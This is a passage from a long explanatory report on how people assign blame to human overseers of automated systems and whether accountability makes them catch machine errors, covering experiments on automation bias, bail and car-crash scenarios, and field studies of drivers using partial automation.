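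Avery's second experiment makes that comparison, but in a case about bail. Its 130 participants read about a judge who set bail at $40,000 for a Black man when $5,000 would have been more usual. The man could not pay and spent a significant time in jail before prosecutors dropped the case, and researchers later suspected racial bias. Half the participants read that an AI had recommended the amount, and half that a human expert had. On a scale from 0 (the judge's fault) to 100 (the adviser's), ratings averaged 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a person. Participants put more of the blame on the judge when the adviser was an AI, but the difference was only about 9 points, so much of the large bias in the car experiment could have nothing to do with machines.

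Avery then tried to correct the bias. He gave the AI version to 80 new people and told half of them about research showing that handovers put the recipient at a disadvantage. The average moved from 38.3 to 49.4, almost exactly equal blame. A judge could tell jurors something similar in a few minutes. But the text was blunt about handovers setting people up to fail, so participants may have been giving the answer they thought he wanted, and in a real trial the manufacturer would call its own expert. There is also no reason to think that equal blame was the right answer.

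### Doing the job and watching it

All those participants were judging a stranger in a story. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) compared people doing a job with people watching them do it. The participants were 30 pairs of engineering students at Tel Aviv University. One student in each pair sorted factory items into intact and defective with help from an alert system, while the other sat behind and watched. Each pair used two alert systems, one that was right 87% of the time and one that was right 69% of the time, about as often as the student would have been alone.

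Douer and Meyer have a formula for a person's causal responsibility, meaning how much the person contributes beyond what the machine has already supplied. If X is the person's action and Y is the machine's output, then:

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will do before anyone has seen the alert, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Someone who always obeys the alert scores 0, because the alert fully predicts their action, and someone who ignores it scores 1. Suppose the alert flags half of all items, and the worker agrees with it 90% of the time, whether or not it flags the item. The uncertainty is 1 bit beforehand and about 0.47 bits afterwards, so the worker's responsibility is 0.47 divided by 1, or about 47%.

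To get the best results, the students should have had 12% of the responsibility with the accurate system and 69% with the poor one. They actually had 49% and 81%, so they overrode the machine too often, especially when it was much better than they were.

Afterwards, the students who had done the sorting rated their own responsibility at 4.5 out of 7 with the poor system and 2.5 with the accurate one. The observers gave them 4.2 and 3.1, distinguishing less between a worker who needed to think and one who was right to follow the machine. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may blame operators who rightly trusted a system. That seems plausible, and they found managers doing so in an earlier study of a factory control room. But the difference here is modest, and ratings out of 7 do not convert into percentages, so the experiment cannot establish whose view was more accurate. The students were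 also biased, since they rated the poor system as worse than themselves when it was just as good.

The formula measures contribution, not fault. The credit officer who approves every refusal without opening the file scores 0, even though her bank would discipline her for not reading the files.

Overseers seem to notice when they have no real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, but for some participants an AI support system greyed out two, four or five of them as unsafe. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others. They also felt they had known less and done less to cause the crash.

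Two options were enough to restore the feeling of responsibility, since people with two felt about as responsible as people with six. A company could use this to make its overseers feel responsible without letting them decide much, and Faas and colleagues warn against giving overseers such "pseudo-choices". Sharing a decision with a machine does not seem to reduce the feeling of responsibility the way losing the choice does. In an economic game run by Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), people felt no less responsible or guilty when they shared a decision with a computer than when they shared it with another person.

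### When the machine gets more blame

Other studies appear to show the opposite bias. Peng Liu of Tianjin University and his colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes of semi-automated cars. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021), participants judged a crash more harshly when the automation caused it than when a human driver did. They placed more blame on the automation and its manufacturer, and thought the victim should receive more compensation. In another experiment with 2,647 people, those who knew no details of the accident blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers.

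The findings conflict mostly because the studies differ in who made the mistake. Liu compared crashes caused only by the machine with crashes caused only by the human. Awad and colleagues found extra blame for the human when both had failed in the same crash. Someone can consistently think that it is worse for a machine to run a person over than for a human to do so, and also that a human who was supposed to be watching the machine should have stopped it.

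Supervising seems to affect blame more than being human does. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people about humans and machines that act independently, with neither supervising the other. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine.

The level of automation also affects how much people blame the human. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes two experiments, with 780 participants in all, about a hospital whose AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. In some versions a nurse had to authorise each decision, in others the nurse stepped in only when necessary, and in others the system ran without human control. Participants held the nurse much less responsible in the last case. They held the nurse almost equally responsible in the first two, although a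 nurse who stepped in only when necessary might never have seen the patient's case.

Similarly, participants in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* thought the supervisor of a supervised AI deserved more punishment than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They thought the other people and companies connected with the AI deserved more punishment when it was fully autonomous.

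The second hospital experiment also varied how well the system had been set up, meaning whether it responded to morally relevant considerations and whether anyone responsible understood what it could and could not do. When the set-up was bad, participants held the hospital's board and IT staff more responsible but did not hold the nurse any less responsible.

This result depends on how the researchers measured responsibility. The hospital participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the board more without blaming the nurse less. Avery's participants had a single scale, on which every point they took from the human went to the machine. Juries that apply comparative fault also have to make the shares add up to 100%. Suppose jurors think the nurse deserves 60 points of blame and the board 40. If they then learn that the board bought a system nobody understood and raise its blame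 to 90 points, the nurse's share falls from 60% to 40%, even though they still give the nurse 60 points. Evidence of bad design can therefore help an overseer in a suit for damages, but it may do little in a criminal trial, where the jury decides only whether the overseer is guilty.

### Why people blame the overseer

Avery thinks machines escape blame because people do not regard them as moral agents. In his bail experiment, participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18. Those rated higher tended to get more of the blame. This explanation fits earlier experiments, reviewed in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, which found that people blame a human-like robot more than a machine-like one when a task goes wrong.

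But the judge also made the final decision, which is a good reason to blame the judge whatever anyone thinks of the AI's moral capacity. The explanation also fits the car crashes poorly. The AI's developers are human, yet Avery's participants blamed them as little as the software. He suggests that people may think of a company and its machine as one thing, or may think about a group of people much as they think about a machine. And if machines got little blame because they lack moral standing, the fully automated car would not have received 75.6 points.

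A simpler explanation is that people blame the human because the human could have intervened. This explains why participants in the hospital results blamed the nurse far less once the nurse had no role in the decision, but not why the Delft participants still blamed drivers who they recognised were less able to intervene. People seem to care much more about whether an overseer had the formal power to step in than about whether the overseer could have used it in time. However, the Delft participants had not heard how badly people perform at this kind of task, and Avery's correction suggests that telling them might have made a difference.

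People also think that overseers knew the risks they were taking on. Many of the Delft participants wrote that the driver had chosen to use the car and had therefore agreed to supervise it, and some referred to the manual. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments, with 2,668 people, about passengers who had no control over the vehicle. When a vehicle hit a pedestrian, participants held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than passengers in an ordinary taxi, apparently because they expected the occupants of driverless cars to foresee the risk. A power to intervene therefore cannot explain the difference.

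The power to intervene and the acceptance of a known risk explain more of these results than moral standing does. A court would also consider such reasons, so it is worth asking whether they justify the blame.

### Is the blame deserved?

A person deserves blame for failing to prevent a harm only if three conditions are met. They knew, or were in a position to know, that something was going wrong; they were able to do something about it; and they had a fair opportunity to do so, meaning that it was not unreasonably hard. The operators at Three Mile Island had difficulty meeting the first condition because their instruments were misleading. An attentive driver who gets half a second's warning does not meet the second. The credit officer can read a letter, but with 240 files a day it is doubtful that she has a fair opportunity to read them all.

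The Delft researchers argue that a driver's responsibility should not exceed the driver's ability to control the car. When the automation has reduced that ability, they think responsibility should shift to the automation, which in practice means the manufacturer. By this standard, their participants judged the drivers unfairly, because they attributed more responsibility to them than ability to control the car.

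Taken literally, though, the rule excuses people who caused their own inability to respond. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but nobody thinks that reduces the blame, because the driver chose to drink and then drive. Rafaela Vasquez could do very little by the time she looked up in Tempe, but she had taken her eyes off the road earlier. A fair judge has to consider what overseers could do when they gave up their ability to respond, not only what they could do in the last second.

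This argument works for phones and films, but much less well for a wandering mind. People do not choose to daydream, and by the time they notice they are doing it, they have already stopped watching. Falling asleep is not a choice either, but people reasonably blame a driver who felt drowsy and carried on, because drowsiness is a warning. Daydreaming often comes without one, and employers usually control the best precautions against it, such as shorter shifts. The Delft participants treated the daydreamer and the driver using the entertainment system alike, which seems to be a mistake about who deserves blame.

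Agreeing to do a job does not make it possible, and people can only accept a risk that they understand. This weakens the argument that overseers are at fault for taking on the role, even though employees know that the job is to watch the machine and car owners can read the manual. Of the 250 people in the Delft experiment, 137 never drove a partially automated car and another 64 rarely did, so they were poorly placed to say what such a driver should have foreseen. Manufacturers and employers know far more about how often overseers fail. If accepting a known risk is a reason for blame, it is a reason to blame Uber at least as much as Vasquez.

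Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend a version of the argument from earlier choices that applies to AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. In one example, an agent handles a research leader's email. She can't check every message without defeating the purpose of having the agent, so she sets its rules in advance and later reviews what it did. They argue that she has to answer for any harm the agent causes, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this "strict moral answerability".

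That seems fair for someone who chose the agent and wrote its rules. It is harder to defend for an employee whose manager did both, since the manager had the earlier opportunity. People can also have to answer for something without deserving blame for it, and the research leader may have a good answer.

### Not looking, or looking and deferring

Overseers can follow a wrong recommendation for different reasons. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, where people follow the machine without checking contrary evidence they could easily have consulted, from strong automation bias, where they know about the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. The paper describes a 1992 flight simulation in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots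 complied, compared with one quarter of those using a traditional checklist. A pilot who complied without looking at the other instruments showed weak bias, while one who saw that they disagreed with the checklist and still trusted it showed strong bias.

Jovchevski and colleagues associate weak bias with negligence. They regard strong bias as deference to the machine, and object to it because the overseer's job was to exercise human judgment. They also think that errors caused by an unreasonable workload are not automation bias. The credit officer's failure to open the letter looks like weak bias and therefore negligence, but her lawyer could reply that the cause was an unreasonable workload, not bias. The bank would point out that she used only 40 of the 120 seconds she had.

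Suppose instead she had read the letter and approved the refusal because she assumed the system knew better. This looks more like recklessness, since she saw the warning. But a reckless person consciously disregards a risk, and she may have sincerely believed there was none. Whether she deserves blame depends on whether that belief was reasonable.

Sometimes it is reasonable to follow a machine against one's own judgment. A student who always obeyed Douer and Meyer's accurate alert would have made about 13 mistakes per 100 items, compared with about 31 without any alert. In some of those 13 cases, the item would have looked different from what the alert indicated, and an observer could say the student should have noticed. But a student who overrode the alert whenever an item seemed to contradict it would have made more mistakes overall.

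A letter proving that the bank has the wrong man is much better evidence than how one item looks, so the officer should have trusted the letter over the system. Deferring to a machine is a fault when the contrary evidence is strong enough to outweigh the machine's record. In hindsight, that evidence will tend to look stronger than it did at the time.

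## Does being held accountable make people catch more machine errors?

Blaming overseers unfairly could still do some good if the threat of blame made credit officers open every letter and safety drivers watch every mile of road. Plenty of people would tolerate some unfairness if it meant fewer deaths and wrongful refusals. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested a mild version of this threat, in which people working with an automated aid expect to justify their decisions afterwards. This expectation often makes students catch more errors, but it made no clear difference to professional pilots. In recent experiments with AI, neither a reminder of legal responsibility nor a cash bonus helped much.

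### How many errors people miss to begin with

The usual baseline comes from *Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA on a series of experiments about automation bias. Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, had 80 students fly a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge went into the red, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the right button. This happened 100 times over eight short flights.

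Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (omission errors), while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (commission errors), even though the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

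They followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. When asked afterwards, they guessed on average that it was right a little over 80% of the time, but the true figure was 94%.

Taking it away would still have been a mistake, because the students who had it gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 out of 100 against 83.7. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, it was worth about 11 extra correct responses. On the other 12, its users got about 5.6 right and the unaided students got nearly all of them, a loss of about six. (Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, even the wrong button, as noticing it, which helps to explain why the unaided students look almost perfect there.)

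So accountability could recover at most about six events in every hundred. If it made people so wary that they ignored the aid altogether, they would lose the 11.

### Accountable for what?

In 2000 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on accountability, again with students in a flight simulation. Four groups each expected to have to justify a different aspect of their work afterwards: their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their response times, or how well they had tracked the target with the joystick. A fifth group was not accountable for anything.

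Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy checked the aid's advice more and made fewer omission and commission errors than the fifth group. Accountability for response times or tracking had no such effect.

This is the best experimental evidence that accountability reduces automation bias, but the effect depends on what people are held accountable for, which employers could easily overlook. A bank that counts how many files its credit officer closes each day is holding her accountable for her response time. That may put her under a great deal of pressure without giving her any reason to open the letter.

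A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 undergraduates searched for targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless they were held accountable.

### Pilots who already had a lot to lose

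Airline pilots are a tougher test of accountability than students taking part for course credit, who have little reason to try hard and might improve under almost any pressure. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials, through simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. The researchers made only some of the pilots accountable for their performance, and those pilots did not do significantly better or worse than the others.

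Some pilots reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation, whichever group they had been in. These pilots were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors.

The study does not establish that feeling accountable makes pilots catch more errors, because the researchers did not assign that feeling at random. Pilots who feel accountable may also be more conscientious, more experienced or more suspicious of computers, and any of these could explain the extra checking. Catching several errors could also make a pilot more comfortable describing himself as someone who takes responsibility. The researchers did this analysis after the main comparison, which could have demonstrated cause and effect, found no significant effect. There are many ways to divide the pilots, and some will show a difference by chance.

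The same problem affects an earlier conference paper by the same four researchers, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). It found less automation bias among people who "perceived themselves as accountable" for their accuracy or performance in a simulated cockpit. The title's causal wording is strong for a comparison based on how accountable people felt.

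There are two possible reasons why imposed accountability showed a benefit for students but not for pilots. It may have helped the pilots a little, but the study was too small to detect the effect because airline pilots are hard to recruit in large numbers. Or the pilots may already have been accountable, since a bad enough lapse could cost them their licences, so an interview with a psychologist added very little.

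If the second explanation is right, adding legal liability would do little to make most overseers catch more errors, because they already have a job to lose. Accountability may still matter for pilots, who might be much more careless with none at all.

### When accountability improves thinking

Most psychological research on accountability does not involve machines. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large body of experiments on human judgment and found that accountability reduces people's biases in some conditions, has no effect in others and makes them worse in others. Hall (2015) lists unwelcome results from the wider literature, including flawed performance evaluations, wasted resources and more stereotyping of older people.

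Accountability helps most under fairly narrow conditions. People must know before they decide that they will be held accountable, they must not know what their audience wants to hear, and the audience should care how they reach the decision. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of this work, told Government Executive (2017) that they also need to respect the audience and must not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He also said that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

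The reasoning behind these conditions is that someone who expects questions but can't guess the questioner's opinion has to prepare for objections from any direction. Tetlock calls this "preemptive self-criticism", and found that people who do it analyse the evidence more carefully, especially whatever doesn't fit. An overseer needs to do the same when a letter in the file contradicts the computer's output.

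People who know their audience's opinion can adopt it instead of working out their own. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) describes a simulated meeting with staff from real advertising agencies. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasised whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

Timing matters because an explanation demanded after a decision comes too late to improve it, and people who have already committed to a decision tend to look for reasons why they were right. This is a problem for anyone who does the same job every day. By her second month, the credit officer has approved thousands of refusals. If she now reports that the system confuses people with similar names, somebody may ask how many of those refusals were wrong.

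She probably also knows what her manager wants, which is for the files to move. So her accountability to the bank fails at least one of Tetlock's conditions and perhaps two, even if the bank has a sincere interest in accuracy. (Whether she then starts choosing whatever is easiest to defend is a separate problem from whether she checks enough.)

### Judging the decision or the result

Process accountability means having to justify how one made a decision, regardless of the result, while outcome accountability means having to answer only for the result. Most workplaces use some of each. For example, a manager might ask a credit officer which documents she read, which is process accountability, and count her wrongful refusals at the end of the year, which is outcome accountability.

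*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments that compare the two kinds of accountability, and most of them favour process accountability. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that it made people less inclined to keep investing in a failing course of action because of what they had already spent. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that it made people's probability judgments better calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. Doney and Armstrong (1996) found that it led people to search for information more thoroughly.

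One explanation is that people who will answer only for the result may become so anxious that their thinking turns rigid, while those who will answer for their method know they are safe if the method was sensible. Another is that people who answer for their method know what to work on, while those told only to be right get little guidance.

In experiments published in 2011, de Langhe and colleagues found that outcome accountability made people better at judgments that required taking in a whole pattern at once, but worse at simple analytical tasks. Reading a busy road may be closer to the pattern judgments, whereas comparing a letter with a credit file is closer to the analytical tasks.

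Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave people a rule for making predictions and found that those held accountable for accuracy were less likely to use it, because they tried to find something better. Patil and colleagues present this as a possible source of ingenuity, and sometimes it will be. But Douer and Meyer's students overrode their accurate alert system too often, and strong pressure to be right could lead an overseer to make the same mistake.

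This seems to conflict with the 2000 simulator experiment, in which holding students accountable for accuracy, a kind of outcome, worked well. It probably worked because the gauges in Skitka's simulations were always correct. Any student who looked at them would get the right answer, so being accountable for accuracy was almost the same as being accountable for checking. The two differ when a careful overseer can still be wrong, as the operators at Three Mile Island could have been with a panel that did not show the water level in the core.

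Patil and colleagues also caution against relying too heavily on the laboratory comparison. In most of the experiments, people who were accountable for their process did not know what the evaluator considered a good process, so they had to work one out. Organisations normally write the process down. A bank officer, for example, can satisfy a written procedure by ticking a box marked "documents reviewed". Process accountability of that sort may produce only conformity, even to a bad procedure.

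The other reason is that some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may come from polite treatment. People in the process groups usually expected an interview in which somebody would ask about their thinking, which suggests respect. In several experiments, people in the outcome groups never met anyone and only stood to earn a bonus. Patil and colleagues note that small changes of wording, from asking people to explain their conclusions to requiring it, can turn a friendly request into a demand. A letter from a prosecutor is an extreme example of such a demand.

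### Checking the output of AI

The simulator studies are more than two decades old and used simple aids. *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) tested accountability in a task much closer to the credit officer's. In the study, 93 people in Austria, most of them psychology students, shortlisted job applicants using a dashboard that appeared to rate each one with AI. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants.

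The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated another because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". People could find these errors only by clicking through from the opening screen to the applicants' details.

One group received only basic instructions. A second also read that such systems make errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third read that Article 22 of the GDPR required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. The third group's instructions closely resemble what a real employer might write. They also meet most of Tetlock's conditions, because participants knew before the task that they would be questioned,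 knew the questions would be about their reasoning, and had no hint of which applicants the questioner preferred.

The responsibility group showed no statistically significant increase in checking over the basic group, and chose no better. The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, people who read it opened about 15 of the most detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the basic group and 10 in the responsibility group.

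The responsibility group agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the GDPR, although they had not checked it measurably more than anyone else. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a sense of responsibility than it looks, because the basic group had read nothing about the GDPR and had no reason to agree.

Even the warning did not lead to better choices. The warned group averaged 4.39 suitable applicants out of five in both tasks, while the basic group averaged 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. Yet across all participants, those who opened more detailed pages tended to choose better. As with the pilots, people who check more may already be better at deciding, so making others check more would not necessarily improve their choices. The task was also too easy to show much improvement, with every group averaging above four out of five.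 The warned group did rate their own decisions more highly, which is a concern for anyone who relies on overseers to report when they are unsure.

With only about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of responsibility. The participants may also have felt watched from the start, as people in experiments tend to, so that an additional reminder made little difference. But the same is true of real overseers. A credit officer who has signed her contract and completed her training already knows that she is responsible, so an email quoting the GDPR is unlikely to change her work much.

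*Bias in the Loop* (2026) was a large experiment, with 2,784 participants. They checked figures that an AI had extracted from tables in companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, and accepted each figure or flagged it as wrong. Offering some participants a bonus for high accuracy had no meaningful effect on how well they did.

A bonus rewards only outcomes. Nobody asks the overseer for an explanation, so it is not full accountability, and the older research suggests that such a reward would work poorly. Still, the bonus should have helped if overseers missed errors mainly because they had no stake in finding them, and it did not help.

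The effort of disagreeing did matter. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged an error, and they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Keeping the record of overrides that the EDPS recommends may therefore discourage overrides if an override takes a written explanation and an approval takes one click. An employer could ask for a brief reason in both cases, although that also takes time.

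Participants' existing attitudes toward AI were the best predictor of their performance. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more of its mistakes. An employer might therefore gain more by choosing its reviewers carefully than by threatening them, though attitudes were also not randomly assigned, so they may not have caused the difference.

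The experiment also varied whether the AI's first three suggested tables were all correct or all contained errors, and this made no meaningful difference either. That seems to conflict with research described in Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, in which people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then failed to notice even obvious errors. Three tables may be too few for people to form a habit of relying on the AI, and most overseers use a system for much longer than that.

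### Moving effort around

Accountability can change what people do without improving the result. In Wilkins (2019), *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, 40 students each ran a simulated hospital in a 16-minute game while a computer agent ran another. They could lend the agent doctors, nurses and surgeons. Half the students read that they would have to justify their strategies to an expert in an interview afterwards. The others were told that a hard drive had broken, so no data was being recorded.

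The students who expected an interview lent the agent an average of 13.9 staff, compared with 9.25 among the other students. As a result, the agent's hospital treated about five more patients and their own treated three fewer. The combined total was 137.6 patients against 135.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The accountable students did not report putting in more effort. León, Chiou and Wilkins later published the work as *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (2021).

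This game is only indirect evidence about oversight, because it had no machine errors to catch. But it suggests that people who expect to be questioned shift their effort towards what they think they will be asked about. The credit officer might read every document in applications from people who seem likely to complain and spend less time on the others, which would look like an improvement to an employer who looked only at complaints.

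### What effort cannot supply

When accountability works, people look at more of the information in front of them. Well-designed accountability might have led the credit officer to use the rest of her two minutes, which was enough time to open one letter.

Holding a bank's reviewer accountable would not give her more time to check each file. Suppose she has 240 files to review in an eight-hour day, which allows two minutes each, but checking the documents properly takes three. If she is as careful as the bank's procedure requires, she will finish 160 and leave 80 undone, and the bank will probably object. Kupfer and colleagues gave their participants an average of one minute per applicant, and note that work pressure may well be worse outside the laboratory.

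Accountability also can't give overseers information they don't have. The students in the simulator experiments didn't face this problem, because they had perfect gauges on the same screen as the faulty aid and knew the gauges were perfect. The pilots of Flight 447 would have known no more about their speed sensors if they had expected to be interviewed after the flight.

It is less clear whether accountability helps people sustain attention. It reduced omission errors in the 2000 experiment, so it can help prevent lapses in a short session. But Skitka's baseline flights lasted a little over an hour in total, with breaks. Participants had to respond to something every 40 seconds on average, and the aid went wrong about every five and a half minutes. The overseer of an automated truck may wait months for a failure. The vigilance decrement is worst in long, empty stretches of monitoring, which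 these experiments did not include, and Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last even in busier work.

Adding a second overseer may not reduce automation bias. In another of Skitka's simulator studies, two-person crews were as prone to it as people working alone. Teaching people about automation bias and encouraging them to verify the aid's directives did help, and worked better than only prompting them to verify. The result for crews makes it less certain that a second Uber employee would have saved Elaine Herzberg, though Uber's drivers had a road to watch as well as a screen. It is weak evidence against having two people review a loan separately, since they would not be sitting side by side, each assuming that the other was checking.

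### From an interview to a lawsuit

None of these experiments threatened participants with liability. The accountable participants expected at most a conversation, in which they risked only some embarrassment in front of a stranger. In Kupfer and colleagues' study, even that conversation never took place, because the researchers told the responsibility group at the end that they did not have to justify anything.

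A lawsuit has far higher stakes than an interview, but it is much less likely and much slower to arrive. Wilkins's students expected their interview within the hour, whatever happened in the game. Uber apparently never reviewed Rafaela Vasquez's videos, and her guilty plea came years after the crash. Psychologists cannot ethically threaten volunteers with prison, so experiments are unlikely to show whether a tiny chance of severe legal consequences makes people catch more errors than an awkward interview they know is coming.

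In principle, negligence law judges process, but only after someone has been harmed. An overseer who skips a hundred checks without anyone being harmed never has to explain herself. The audience is also wrong by Tetlock's standards, because the claimant's lawyer has well-known views about what the overseer should have done, and the overseer is under strong pressure to defend a decision she can no longer change.

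An employer could come much closer than a lawsuit does to the conditions that worked in the laboratory. The bank could pick one in every thousand of the officer's decisions at random, whether or not anyone had complained, and ask her to explain it to a respected colleague. She would have such a conversation about every four working days, without knowing beforehand which decision would be picked or what the colleague thought of it. Nobody has tested this arrangement against the threat of liability. It would also take some of her time, and the bank has so far been unwilling to give her more.

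## Do drivers who are legally responsible keep watching the road?

The law normally treats the person in the driver's seat as the driver, even while the car is steering itself. People who use partial driving automation on public roads therefore risk being sued on every trip, a risk that psychologists cannot impose on volunteers in an experiment. Researchers have filmed these drivers for weeks at a time. Many ate, groomed themselves or handled their phones while the automation was on, and some did so more as they got used to it. Alerts that came within seconds changed what drivers did, though part of what they learned was how to silence the alerts.

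The field studies compare the same people with the automation on and off, which tests whether liability is enough to keep them attentive. They can't show whether liability has any effect, because the drivers are liable either way. Measuring that effect would require similar drivers in similar cars who were not liable, and there are hardly any. The UK plans to protect people in self-driving cars from prosecution, but they would not provide a fair comparison because they also would not have to watch the road.

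### A month in a borrowed Volvo

The best-known study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twenty volunteers each borrowed a car for a month. Ten had a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and the distance to the car in front. The other ten had a Volvo S90 that also offered Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that keeps the car centered in its lane. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they used a phone or the car's controls by hand, or took both hands off the wheel.

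According to the corrected figures for IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), Volvo drivers using Pilot Assist were more than three times as likely to be disengaged after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel. The original report said they were more than twice as likely to be disengaged. The researchers later found errors in how they had coded the Volvo videos. They recoded all of them and dropped the Range Rovers from the analysis.

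IIHS's correction compares both figures with the start of the study, but the figure of 17 is probably a comparison with manual driving. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same ten people again, along with 19 new ones. In the last two weeks, the original ten's odds of having both hands off the wheel were 17.4 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, and 9.6 times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. Even in the last two weeks, they had both hands off for only 6.2% of the time they used Pilot Assist.

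The larger study also measured distraction more broadly, including eating and grooming as well as using a phone or the car's controls. The table shows the percentage of highway driving time that each group spent on these activities. Volvo updated the software twice during the research, so the groups had slightly different systems.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
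|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 drivers, original software | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B: 10 drivers, steadier lane-centring | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C: 9 drivers, steadier lane-centring and more urgent alerts | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they did not trust it yet. In the last two weeks, they were more distracted with it than without it. Their legal position was the same all month, so liability cannot explain why they were careful at first, and it did not keep them careful later.

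The figures for groups A and B are not robust, though. Group B's data for weeks 3 and 4 include only about 36 minutes of driving with Pilot Assist, and nearly all the distraction was eating, grooming and similar activities, so a few long episodes could account for the result. Group C used the system for about 26 hours and was distracted for roughly a third of that time from the beginning. But the researchers had changed their recruitment to find frequent highway drivers, and their training for this group emphasised the system's benefits, so nobody can tell whether the software, the training or the choice of drivers made the difference. Statistical tests found that overall distraction was clearly higher than in manual driving only for group B in the last two weeks and group C in the first two.

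A driver can also eat a sandwich while watching the road. Still, these people knew cameras were filming them, and they were distracted 10% to 19% of the time even when they did all the driving themselves. Liability does not make drivers fully attentive in an ordinary car, so it would be surprising if it did in a car that steers itself.

*A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, a study by the American research charity AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, found a similar change over a longer period. People new to partial automation at first paid more attention to their surroundings with it than without it. After six to eight weeks, their attention under automation had fallen significantly on the simpler of the highways tested. Their brain activity did not show a matching drop in engagement, so their attention may have fallen less than their gaze suggested.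 The systems also issued more warnings as drivers gained experience.

### What drivers believe about liability

Liability can only make drivers careful if they know about it. In Policygenius' *2022 Self-Driving Cars Survey*, 1,500 American drivers split evenly on whether the driver or the manufacturer should be responsible for a crash while self-driving features are in control. Their answers don't show whether they know who is legally responsible, since people can know the law and disagree with it.

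In a survey reported in The Shop's *Consumers Concerned by Driver Liability in Self-Driving Vehicles*, people most often expected the maker of the software or hardware to be liable for a crash in a self-driving vehicle. When asked about cars that already have self-driving features, 41% said they would rarely or never use those features if doing so made the driver liable. With partial automation, the driver is normally liable already. Some respondents may not have known that, or they may have been imagining a more advanced car because the term used in the survey was "self-driving".

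Drivers' beliefs about what their cars can do also vary widely between systems. Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022) reports that 53% of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, as were 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users, although all three systems require the driver to supervise. Different kinds of people buy these cars, but the gap is so large that each system's design and marketing probably influence drivers more than the law does.

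### Reminding drivers of their responsibility

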